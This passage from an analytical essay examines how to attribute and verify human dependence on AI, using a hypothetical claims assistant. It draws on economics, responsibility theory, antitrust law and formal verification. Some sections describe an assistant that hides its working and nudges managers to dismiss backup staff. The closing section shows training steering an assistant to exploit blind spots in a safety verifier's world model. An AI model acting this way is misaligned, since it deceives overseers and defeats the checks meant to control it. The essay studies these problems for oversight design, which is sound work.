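Dependence spreads most directly through prices. Suppose the assistant cuts the cost of settling a claim from $50 to $30. The first insurer to adopt it can lower its premiums, and the others then lose customers unless they adopt it too. Their managers choose knowingly, but from worse options than they had a year earlier. Plain service would cut costs just as much, so price pressure alone adds nothing to the harm attributable to the assistant when plain service is the reference policy. But price pressure does spread any fault in the assistant's conduct to more offices. If the assistant hides its working, clerks lose their skills at every insurer that competition pushes into buying it.

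Alternatives to AI also disappear. An agency that supplies temporary claims clerks closes once most insurers have automated and too few hire from it. Insurers in the town then lose that backup if their AI is suspended. Experienced clerks retrain for other occupations, and colleges stop teaching claims handling. An insurer that dismissed its clerks could once have hired them back from a rival, but not after they have left the trade.

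Standards can also form around the tool. Garages and hospitals might start submitting claims in a format that the assistant reads easily and people do not, which slows down clerks everywhere. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes a similar process in programming. Tools, training data, benchmarks and skills develop around particular AI platforms, and each makes the others more useful. This can lead to *software production lock-in*, where an organisation's ability to make and change software is tied to one AI model or platform. The paper's support for this comes partly from cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces make it hard to change providers. The rebuilding of the Pentagon's Maven software after the ban on Claude is a more direct example.

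### The missing part of a comparison

These effects distort any comparison between users and non-users. Suppose 50 insurers use the assistant and 50 don't, and in a one-week suspension each user loses 50 and each non-user loses 20. The total loss is 50 × 50 + 50 × 20 = 3,500, all of it due to adoption, because nobody would lose anything if nobody had adopted the assistant. Multiplying the difference of 30 between the groups by the number of users gives only 1,500. If non-users lost as much as users, the comparison would show no effect. Assigning the assistant at random would not fix this, because the non-users would still share a labour market with the users.

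Munro, Wager and Xu (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, show how to recover the missing part when it passes through prices. They define the *direct effect* as the change in a participant's own outcome when that participant receives a treatment. The *indirect effect* is the change in everybody else's outcomes. In a large market with one price p, the two approach

direct effect = y(1, p) − y(0, p)

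indirect effect = −(dy/dp) ÷ (dz/dp) × [z(1, p) − z(0, p)]

Here y is the average outcome with the treatment (1) or without it (0), and z is *excess demand*, the quantity that participants want to buy minus the quantity they offer for sale. The two derivatives are averages over the whole market. The direct effect compares treated and untreated participants at the same price. The indirect effect combines how far the treatment moves the price with how much that movement changes the average participant's outcome.

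For a worked case, take offices whose managers have already dismissed their reserve clerks. A suspension costs such an office 70 if its remaining clerks are in practice and 100 if their skills have faded. Suppose these figures come from a town where half of the assistants hide their working, and that they include the wages of temporary clerks. An office with practised clerks needs 2 temporary clerks for the week, and an office with faded skills needs 8. Every $1,000 on the weekly wage attracts 2 temporary clerks per office. The average office needs 5, so the wage settles at $2,500. Other shares of hidden working lead to other wages:

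| Assistants that hide their working | Weekly wage | Cost to an office with practised clerks | Cost to an office with faded skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $1,000 | 67 | – |
| **Half** | $2,500 | 70 | 100 |
| **All** | $4,000 | – | 112 |

A trial in the middle town compares 100 with 70 and finds an effect of 30. But if every assistant went from showing its working to hiding it, the cost per office would rise by 45, from 67 to 112. The formula gives the other 15. An extra $1,000 on the wage costs the average office 5, because it hires five clerks, and reduces excess demand by 2 clerks per office. Hidden working raises an office's need by 6 clerks, so the indirect effect is 5 ÷ 2 × 6 = 15. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly here because every relationship is a straight line and exactly half of the assistants hide their working. If only a fifth did, the same calculation would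 give about 34 instead of 45. In general, the sum only approximates the effect of treating everybody.

In the middle town, even an office whose own assistant does not hide its working pays 3 more than it would if no assistant hid its working. A regulator who examined only each developer's own customers would never hold anyone responsible for that increase.

An ordinary randomised trial is enough to estimate the direct effect. To estimate the indirect effect, Munro and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to the prices participants face, which an online marketplace can do through its fees. A regulator might do this by varying a subsidy for temporary clerks during suspension drills. The method assumes that participants affect each other only through prices and that average behaviour responds smoothly to them. These assumptions fail for file formats, which have no price, and for agency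 closures, which happen all at once. For such effects, the regulator could compare whole towns if clerks, customers and formats rarely cross between them. This may not be possible for an assistant sold nationwide, because every town may already be affected.

### When most firms stop checking

Adoption by others can change how carefully a firm uses an assistant, as well as whether it uses one. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models a choice between checking an AI's output and delegating, which means accepting it with little scrutiny. The benefit of either path to one user is

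U(n) = P(n) ÷ C + r × n

where n is the number of users on that path, P the quality of the result, C the effort, and r the gain from each additional user who does the same. The quality of delegated work falls once many people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can recognise them.

Suppose each of 100 insurers either checks the assistant's files or passes them on unread. Checking takes an effort of 2 and gives a quality of 10. Delegating takes an effort of 1 and gives a quality of 4, less 0.01 for every insurer that delegates. Each insurer's payoff is its quality divided by its effort, plus r for every insurer, itself included, that makes the same choice. Let r be 0.03, perhaps because garages expect every insurer to pay at the usual speed. If all the insurers check, each gets 5 + 3 = 8. If all delegate, each gets 3 + 3 = 6, but one that went back to checking alone would get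 only about 5. The tipping point is 80 delegating insurers. Below it, a delegating insurer gains by returning to checking, and above it, a checking insurer gains by delegating.

Hila calls the result delegation lock-in and also a prisoner's dilemma, in which delegating is each insurer's best choice whatever the others do. The formula does not have to produce a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, delegating is the better choice only when at least 80 insurers do it, so a regulator who persuaded 21 of them to resume checking could then stop intervening. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would all delegate again as soon as the pressure ended. The model contains no data to show which description fits real offices. Better outcomes are also possible in the model, including a lasting minority of careful users and rules on auditing or disclosure that make checking worthwhile.

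When adoption has a tipping point, the amount of dependence attributable to an AI system's conduct varies with how many firms already rely on it. Suppose an assistant sounds more certain than it should, and this leads five insurers in a market of 100 to stop checking its work. If 50 others already delegate to it, the five have good reason to resume checking, so the assistant's conduct adds no delegating insurers in the end. If 78 others already do, the five bring the total to 83 and the remaining 17 follow, so the same conduct adds 22.

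### How far a supplier can move its users

Regulators rarely know how close a market is to such a point. They may find it easier to ask what a supplier could do to its present users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in its users that it could cause by any action open to it at a given time:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

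In this formula, z(u) describes user u as things stand, z_f(u) describes the same user if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference. An investigator doesn't have to define the market's boundaries or know the firm's prices or motives.

In the earlier example of 100 offices, 20 managements would dismiss their reserve clerks without advice and 60 would do so with it. The distance is 1 if the advice changes an office's decision and 0 if it doesn't. An average from a trial gives a lower bound on the developer's power. Here the trial shows that the advice changes at least 40 decisions, so the power is at least 0.4. If the 20 distrust machines and would do the opposite of what one recommends, the advice changes 80 decisions and the power is at least 0.8.

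A supplier's performative power also limits how much it can gain by changing people's behaviour. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes *learning*, which improves a prediction under current conditions, from *steering*, which changes people's behaviour to make it easier to predict. For example, an assistant can learn to handle unusual insurance policies, or it can persuade insurers to stop selling them. A supplier with little performative power gains little from steering, so it might as well improve its product.

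*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power for web search. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and over five months it recorded about 57,000 queries. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Where advertisements or shopping boxes also appeared above the results, the drop reached 66%. The effect on Bing looked larger, but participants made too few Bing searches for a precise estimate.

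The experiment was modelled on the European Commission's case against Google, in which the Commission fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. It had few participants, who may not have been typical, though each search gave a separate random comparison. In the other search experiment, reversing Bing's results drove few users away. The results here show that people can stay with a search engine while the order of its results determines much of what they read. The comparable measurement for dependence would be how far a developer could change staffing or skills, which are much harder for people to change than clicks.

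In the theoretical model of Hardt and colleagues, a firm's power is limited by how much better its service is than the users' best alternative. If two firms offer perfect substitutes and every user goes to whichever is more generous, users will switch rather than adapt to a demanding supplier. Each firm's power therefore falls to zero at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its policy alone. In a related model with users spread evenly over several firms, firms that collude regain the power of a monopolist.

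A score of zero is possible even when users cannot do without the service. For example, an insurer that can choose between two equally good assistants can ignore either developer's wishes, but it may have no staff left who can settle a claim by hand.

### Two assistants that would each have been enough

A related problem arises when two substitute systems have both behaved badly. Suppose the insurer uses one assistant to settle claims and a competing one for second opinions. Both hide their working and advise the managers to dismiss the reserve clerks. Either one alone would have raised the enforcement cost from 40 to 100.

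| Assistants that behave this way | Enforcement cost |
|---|---|
| **Neither** | 40 |
| **Only one** | 100 |
| **Both** | 100 |

If the first had provided plain service, the cost would still have been 100, so its but-for effect is 0. The same is true of the second. Together they raised the cost by 60. The Shapley value assigns 30 to each, because whichever is counted first adds 60 and the other adds nothing.

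Splitting the harm equally weakens a limit on each assistant, although it seems fair. If the total harm is 60 and the limit is 50, one assistant acting alone would break the rule, but two that do the same thing would each have a share of 30 and comply. With ten, each share would be 6. A regulator could avoid this by applying the limit to the combined effect of all the assistants in an office, but each developer would then bear a risk from competitors whose conduct it can't control. Assigning the full 60 to each assistant would avoid that risk, but the assigned amounts would add up to more than the harm.

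### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question of whether someone caused an outcome with a *degree of responsibility*:

degree = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this person's action would decide the outcome. Someone who is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Each of the two assistants has a degree of 1/2, because one change by its competitor would make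 its conduct decisive.

The measure is more useful when there are many adopters. Suppose the agency for temporary clerks needs at least 30 of the town's 100 insurers as customers, and an insurer that adopts the assistant stops using the agency. If 71 adopt, the agency closes, and each of the 71 could have saved it by not adopting, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all 100 adopt, 29 others would have to return before one more could save the agency, and the degree falls to 1/30. Each insurer can then accurately say that its own decision hardly mattered, although the outcome is just as bad.

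These degrees cannot serve as shares of a bill, since they add up to 71 in the first case and about 3.3 in the second. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that they do not behave like probabilities either, and gives an example in which a voter with 8 votes and a voter with 3 both support the winner. The large voter has a degree of 1. The small one gets 1/2, since its 3 votes would decide the result if the large voter split its votes 4 to 4. The Shapley value for the same election gives the small voter nothing if the large voter must cast all its votes together, because those 8 votes always win. So whether a small insurer shares responsibility for the agency's closure could depend on whether a large one might have automated only half of its offices.

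An insurer usually has to decide before it knows how many others will adopt. For decisions made under uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person knows. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman who fires it is fully responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If an insurer thinks it equally likely that 71 or all 100 insurers will adopt, itself included, its degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/30, or about 0.52. The assistant's developer sees its own sales figures, so it may know that the seventy-first sale is close when none of its customers do.

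### A market that nobody could reconstruct

All of these calculations assume we know what would have happened under other combinations of choices. An American appeals court had to decide *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) without knowing this. The government argued that Microsoft had protected its monopoly in operating systems by obstructing the Netscape Navigator browser and the Java programming platform. Either might have let software run on any computer, which would have made Windows easier to replace. Microsoft answered that nobody had shown a causal link. The trial judge had indeed found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have created real competition if Microsoft had left them alone.

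The court still held Microsoft liable for maintaining its monopoly. It reasoned that neither the plaintiffs nor the court could confidently reconstruct how the products would have developed, and that requiring a reconstruction would encourage monopolists to act earlier, while their rivals were still unproven. It instead asked the easier questions of whether excluding young competitors is the kind of conduct reasonably capable of contributing significantly to continued monopoly power, and whether Navigator and Java were plausible threats when Microsoft acted. The court drew on an antitrust treatise for the principle that a defendant should bear "the uncertain consequences of its own undesirable conduct".

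Much depends on what counts as "undesirable". Microsoft's version of Java was incompatible with the original but ran faster on Windows, which attracted programmers. The court did not hold Microsoft liable for developing and promoting it. It did hold Microsoft liable for deceiving programmers about its development tools, which led some to write Windows-only programs without realising it. Programmers' own choices increased their dependence on Windows in both cases, but the court distinguished choices influenced by good performance from those influenced by deception.

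A commentary from Competition Policy International (2020) warns against stretching the ruling, because the lenient test covers only causation and a court must still find that the conduct was anticompetitive. Melamed, who was acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division during the Microsoft appeal, also treats the test as sufficient only in certain cases. He contrasts it with *Rambus v. FTC* (2008), which he argued for Rambus. The Federal Trade Commission had accused Rambus, a memory chip designer, of hiding its patent plans from a body that was setting an industry standard. The same appeals court set aside the Commission's decision because the body might have chosen Rambus's technology even if it had known about the plans. If so, the concealment deprived the body only of a chance to negotiate lower royalties, which the court did not count as harm to competition.

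A regulator of claims assistants could borrow the Microsoft test and ask whether hidden working is reasonably capable of making a suspension much more expensive. It clearly is, and the regulator would not need to know what the managers would have done otherwise. Because the test produces no figure, it suits a ban on hidden working better than a cap of 50. The court also wanted stronger evidence of causation before imposing a drastic remedy such as breaking up the company. Similarly, the regulator could rely on fairly weak evidence to make the assistant show its working but would need stronger evidence to force it off the market.

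### Dependence without a culpable system

The Microsoft test doesn't help if nobody behaves badly. Suppose all 100 insurers use assistants that provide plain service, and managers dismiss the reserve clerks on their own initiative to keep up with competitors. Suspending the assistants for a week then costs each insurer $70,000, or $7 million in total, not counting the closed agency and the clerks who have left the trade. The cost attributable to each assistant is still zero.

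Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that something like this could happen to whole societies. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people would lose influence over all three, and the loss could become permanent. The argument does not depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities or on a system openly turning against its users. Each step could be a reasonable response to competition.

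*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents and has no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. On this view, examining each system's conduct would miss most of the problem.

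The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be a very good outcome, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be right if the AI really is aligned, but people need to be able to suspend a system in case they are wrong about its alignment.

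Another objection is that people who own the companies and the AI systems can change a system's goals when they dislike the results, so a loss of control would require either misaligned AI or a few owners acting against everyone else. Defenders reply that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King has no say in how the government spends it. But British monarchs lost that power through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, so the example is a poor match for a quiet transfer that nobody resisted. The disagreement is largely about whether the people in charge would notice what was happening and act together. Competition makes acting together harder, because an owner who holds back alone falls behind the others.

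*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It finds that such accounts assume technology progresses without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Interruptions would matter in the claims market, because after a few long outages managers would remember why they once paid for reserve clerks, and the agency might stay in business.

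*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. This is the most practical of the replies, and its strength depends on how the difficulty of responding changes over time. In the example of the 100 insurers, nobody has to intervene while fewer than 80 delegate, because the insurers that delegate have reason to return to checking claims. Once all 100 delegate, a regulator has to get more than 20 to return to checking at the same time, and each of those must first find clerks who still know how to check a claim.

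## Proving a claim about attribution when human behaviour is uncertain

The calculations so far are based on assumptions about what the managers would have done without the assistant's advice, or at least how likely they were to do it. Anyone who certifies an assistant before it goes into service doesn't have this information, so the proof has to hold whatever the managers turn out to be like.

### Listing what people might do

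Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing what people might do without assigning probabilities, an approach they call *nondeterminism*. They prefer this to a highly accurate model of people, which would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. The verifier has to check the specification against every combination of the listed behaviours, so a proof doesn't depend on guesses about which behaviours are likely.

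This works well for a limit on total cost. Suppose the list for the managers has two entries, keeping the reserve clerks and dismissing them. Under plain service, the enforcement cost after a year is 40 or 70, so the verifier can certify that it stays below 80. With the actual assistant, the cost is 50 or 100, so the verifier cannot certify this. The method's drawback is its caution, since an assistant can fail because of something that managers would almost never do.

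A limit on attributable cost is harder to prove than a limit on total cost. A *run* is one possible history of the office from deployment to the end of the year. One run can show that the total cost has exceeded 80, but it can't show that the attributable cost has exceeded 50, because a total cost of 100 breaks that limit if the reference cost is 40 but not if it is 70. Rules about sets of runs are called *hyperproperties*, a term from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009). Many early examples concerned computer security. For instance, a program keeps a password secret only if using a different password would not change anything an outsider sees, and checking that takes at least two runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) adds requirements about knowledge and robustness.

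Dalrymple and colleagues allow hyperproperties in a safety specification, but a rule that compares two runs can fail badly when the people in them behave nondeterministically.

### Free choices and matched choices

The verifier has to pair a choice in the actual run with a choice in the reference run, which causes a problem if the two may differ freely. Suppose an assistant provides exactly plain service. The managers might dismiss the reserve clerks in the actual run, for a cost of 70, and keep them in the reference run, for a cost of 40. The proof has to cover this pair, so the worst-case charge is 30 even though the assistant did exactly what the reference policy requires, and no assistant could comply with a budget below 30.

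Requiring the managers to make the same choice in both runs corrects the charge for plain service to 0, but it also removes any effect the advice has on that choice. The actual assistant's charge is then 50 − 40 = 10 if they keep the clerks and 100 − 70 = 30 if they dismiss them. It is never 60, which is the right answer when the managers acted on the advice. An assistant could therefore persuade every insurer in the country to dismiss its reserve clerks and still meet a budget of 50.

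The table gives the worst-case charge for four assistants. In the last column, the managers' choices may depend on the assistant's advice but on nothing else it does.

| Assistant | Free choices | Matched choices | Choices that respond to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain service** | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shows its working, advises dismissal** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Hides its working, gives no advice** | 60 | 30 | 30 |
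| **Hides its working, advises dismissal** | 60 | 30 | 60 |

In the first two columns, the amount of dependence attributed to an assistant is the same whether or not it gave the advice. With free choices, that amount is too high for assistants that didn't give the advice, and with matched choices it is too low for those that did.

Matched choices are a natural assumption for machinery. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) describes a method for finding why a system with several timed components broke a timing requirement. The method keeps the original actions and delays for every event outside the suspected cause and lets the events inside it vary. An analyst applying it to the claims office would have to decide whether the dismissals are part of the suspected cause. The choices are matched if the dismissals are left out and free if they are included.

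### Using the same rule in both runs

The last column assumes that each group of managers follows one of four fixed rules for responding to advice: always keep the clerks, always dismiss them, do what the assistant recommends, or do the opposite. Which rule applies is still unknown, but the verifier uses the same one in both runs. For plain service, it therefore compares the office with itself, so the charge is 0. The actual assistant's charge reaches 60 if the managers do what it recommends.

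Verification researchers call such a rule a *scheduler*. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a logic that compares independent runs and can express one notion of causation, but it covered only systems in which chance determines every step. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) extended the approach to systems that also contain open choices, where a specification must identify the scheduler that governs each run.

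The extension made verification much harder. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can settle every such question, but a computer can often quickly check comparisons between weighted sums of probabilities, whether or not the runs share a scheduler. A limit on the average attributable cost has this form. The average cost of a run is the sum of 40, 50, 70 and 100, each weighted by the probability of ending in the corresponding state, so the verifier can calculate the average for each run separately and subtract.

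A limit on harm to each individual office is harder to prove, because it depends on which outcome in one run is paired with which outcome in the other. Such limits generally require *self-composition*, in which the verifier models two copies of the system side by side, so an office with 1,000 possible states becomes a model with a million pairs of states.

An assistant that passes a two-run rule can also fail it once the regulator learns more. Consider a lenient rule, under which every outcome with the actual assistant must lie within 50 of *some* possible outcome under plain service. The actual assistant passes, since 100 is close enough to 70 and 50 is close enough to 40. Then the insurer promises never to dismiss its reserve clerks on its own initiative. This rules out the 70 in the reference run and leaves only the 40, which is too far from 100, so the assistant fails. For an ordinary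 safety rule, ruling out some behaviours can never invalidate a proof. The Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* notes that this does not always hold for hyperproperties.

Fixed response rules avoid both errors in the table, but they don't determine which rule the managers follow. Once the managers have received the advice and dismissed the clerks, the expected attributable cost is 60 − 30p, as before, where p is the probability that they would have dismissed the clerks without the advice. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected cost could be anything from 30 to 60. The verifier therefore can't certify that the assistant stayed within a budget of 50, and the regulator can't show that it exceeded that budget.

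### What a trial can settle

A developer can narrow this range by withholding the staffing advice from randomly chosen offices. Let a be the share of offices that dismiss their reserve clerks with the advice and b the share that do so without it. Among the offices that followed the advice, p lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) ÷ a  and  min(a, b) ÷ a

The lower end is the value if as many managers as possible do the opposite of what the assistant recommends, and the upper end is the value if as few as possible do.

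| Dismissals with advice | Dismissals without | Range of p | Attributable cost after a dismissal | Within a budget of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0 to 0.17 | 55 to 60 | No |
| 60% | 20% | 0 to 0.33 | 50 to 60 | Undecided |
| 60% | 50% | 0.17 to 0.83 | 35 to 55 | Undecided |
| 90% | 50% | 0.44 to 0.56 | 43 to 47 | Yes |

A trial can therefore settle the matter in either direction, but it may also leave it open.

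*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates bounds of this kind for models with many steps. It considers every complete response rule, meaning a rule that fixes what follows each combination of state and action. A model with 10 states and 3 actions has 10³⁰ such rules, too many to search, but the paper proves that short formulas can replace the search.

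The bounds are often useless without further assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, with three states, the data were compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for a counterfactual probability, and such ranges compound over several steps. The paper adds two assumptions, which in the example reduce the range to a single value, 0.4. One, *counterfactual monotonicity*, holds that having observed an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual world. For the claims office, this means managers who dismissed their clerks when given the advice are at least as likely as the average manager to have done so without it, so p is at least b. In the third row of the table, p is then at least 0.5, the attributable cost falls to between 35 and 45, and the assistant complies.

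Like noise monotonicity, this is an assumption about people that no trial can check. If it is false, the cost may be as high as 55.

A real trial also has sampling error, which *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) takes into account. Its bounds hold for every causal model and every set of probabilities that the data allow. If the trial in the last row of the table had 100 offices in each group, the 90% would be uncertain by about 6 points and the 50% by about 10. The range of the attributable cost would widen from 43–47 to roughly 39–51, and the assistant's compliance could no longer be certified. With 400 offices in each group, the range would be about 41–49, and compliance could be certified again.

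The 2026 paper also gives a method for searching for the fewest changes to a system's actions that would have led to a good enough outcome under every remaining model. Dropping the advice might have brought the claims office's total cost down to 50 or left it at 100, depending on the managers, but showing the working would have brought it down to 70 in either case. If the goal is a total cost of at most 80, the regulator can therefore prove that showing the working would have been enough on its own, without knowing how much of the 100 to attribute to the assistant.

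Trials that withhold a single feature are practical. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that knew their answers to a survey, or one that did neither. Over the five days, people came to see the chatbot as closer and more useful, mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. An investigator who had studied only the personalised versions might have attributed those changes to personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed.

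### Limits on influence and human review

We can also narrow the range by showing that the advice can't change many decisions. If the share of all offices where it changes the decision is at most q, the expected attributable cost after a dismissal is at most 30 + 30q ÷ a. With dismissals in 60% of offices, the assistant complies if q is at most 40%.

Performative power, as Hardt and colleagues define it, would limit how much the system could change people's behaviour, but trials give only a lower bound on it, because an untested change to the system might have a larger effect. A safety proof needs an upper bound, which is easier to get by changing how people decide. If managers had to file a staffing plan before the assistant could comment on it, the regulator could count the plans that changed afterwards.

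Such records would also make it possible to adjust a system while it runs. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a rule that keeps the average counterfactual harm close to a limit ε set by the user. After each round, a threshold τ changes to

max(0, τ + η(E − ε))

where E is the harm in that round and η the size of the adjustment. Harm above the limit makes the system more cautious, and once τ reaches 1 no further harm occurs until it falls again. If E is at most 1 and τ starts at 0, an η of 0.05 allows at most about 21 units of harm beyond the limit, however long the system runs. The proof needs no model of human behaviour. But somebody has to find out after every round whether the system did harm, and for the dismissals that is the very fact in dispute unless the managers filed their plans first.

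*CIVeX* (2026) instead proposes a verifier that checks each action before a language-model agent takes it. The verifier approves an action only if the lower confidence limit on its benefit is at least zero under every causal graph on a list. If the true graph is on the list, the probability that the verifier approves a harmful action is at most α. With α at 5%, if the verifier approves only a tenth of proposed actions, half of the actions it approves could still be harmful. The tests covered operations such as restarting a service or changing a database index, where engineers can write down the plausible graphs more easily than for a manager's staffing decisions.

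Someone also has to check that the list of graphs is complete. One of the higher levels on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models requires experts to audit the whole causal model. In the claims office, an experienced clerk might object to the assumption that managers respond only to advice. If managers also dismiss the reserve clerks when they notice that the regular clerks can no longer settle claims alone, the worst-case charge for an assistant that hides its working and gives no advice rises from 30 to 60.

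Reviewers can also make mistakes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that realistic simulations encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. It would therefore be sensible for the clerk to criticise the assumptions before seeing any predictions.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system in use and disable it if the world model proves inaccurate. Because some systems can't simply be switched off, they call for a backup that can take over safely. In the claims office, the reserve clerks were the backup. By the time the monitor detects that more managers are dismissing reserve clerks than the world model allowed for, disabling the assistant for a week causes a loss of 100.

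### People whom the system has already changed

All these estimates use data about people, and an assistant that has been on the market for some time has already influenced many of them. Suppose that when it was new, 60% of managers who received its advice dismissed their reserve clerks, compared with 20% of those who didn't. If nobody did the opposite of what it recommended, the attributable cost after a dismissal was 50. A few years later, managers who never received the advice have heard about it from those who did, and 50% of them dismiss their clerks. A new trial would put the attributable cost at 35, because the assistant's influence has spread to the comparison group.

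Switching the assistant off for a while does not return managers to how they were before they used it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to be blocked from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone had access again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey. If the same people had alternated between the two conditions, the effect of one would therefore have carried over into the other. The reduction was also larger for people who had held their accounts longer, but it did not vary with daily time spent on AI, so results from recent adopters may not apply to established users.

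Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depend on it heavily would presumably refuse. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in an experiment that began in August 2025. It paid 57 software developers $50 an hour and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. An increasing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Developers returning from an earlier METR study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the data were compatible with anything from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because the tasks and people that benefit most were missing. Experiments meant to measure dependence on AI therefore tend to lose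 the people who depend on it most.

Withholding advice can also change how people treat the advice they still get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a personal finance experiment comparing an AI that advised on every decision with one that stayed silent on a random subset. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of it when the AI was sometimes silent, and people who didn't tended to accept less. The main reason seems to be that people who consider themselves knowledgeable find it tiring to keep weighing recommendations against their own judgement. A regulator who withheld the staffing advice from an office in only some months would therefore be studying a different assistant from one that always advises. Withholding it from whole offices for the whole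 year avoids most of this problem.

A correct estimate can become outdated when people change their habits. In the trial, managers dismissed their reserve clerks in 90% of offices with the advice and 50% without it, which put the attributable cost between 43 and 47. Suppose several long outages then teach managers to value these clerks, so that only 20% dismiss them unprompted, though 90% still do so when the assistant tells them to. The attributable cost rises to between 53 and 57, and an assistant with a valid certificate is now in breach although its conduct hasn't changed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a fixed period and shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode if it fails to qualify again. That would help if the period is shorter than the time managers take to change their habits.

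### Actions whose influence the model misses

The errors discussed so far arise by accident, but a system trained to score well according to a world model can also learn to exploit that model's errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) observes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose the assistant shows its working, so that only dismissals raise the enforcement cost, by 30 each. According to the world model, advice raises dismissals from 20 to 60 in every 100 offices, which gives an average attributable cost of 12. If the assistant instead drafts a budget that leaves out the reserve clerks, the model predicts no effect, because the model's designers never thought of that case. In reality, the draft budget raises dismissals to 70, and the average attributable cost is 15.

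| | Cost in the world model | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Advises dismissal** | 12 | 12 |
| **Leaves the clerks out of a draft budget** | 0 | 15 |

A developer who rewards contract renewals and uses the world model to penalise attributable cost will train the assistant to draft such budgets. Drafting them brings renewals without a penalty, so training reinforces it even if the assistant has no plan to deceive the verifier.

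*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as *exploitable* when one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality, as in the table. The paper proves that such a pair always exists among policies that may change over time, unless the model and reality give the same ranking of all policies or one of them gives every policy the same score. Similar results hold for other large sets of policies. Restricting the system to a short list of permitted policies doesn't guarantee that exploitability can be avoided either. An imperfect but safe substitute for a reward function exists for almost any finite list of policies, but the paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models.

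This weakens the guarantee that a model wrong with probability at most ε per step will be right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the developer estimates ε from ordinary office life, where assistants rarely draft budgets, the estimate will be too low for an assistant that training has steered towards drafting them. The regulator would do better to repeat the trial with the finished assistant, withholding each of its features in turn, including those that are harmless according to the model.

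It might also matter whether the assistant's internal model predicts the dismissals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an AI's observed behaviour bounds the harm its internal model attributes to its actions, compared with a default decision. Narrow bounds could help distinguish an assistant that chose the draft budget for its effect on staffing from one that had merely learned that such budgets precede renewals.

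*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a partial remedy. If the regulator tolerates small reversals in the ranking, the model is safe to plan with up to some time horizon. The advice in the claims office led to a dismissal only after nine months, so a guarantee with a six-month horizon would not cover it.

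## Limiting total dependence whoever caused it

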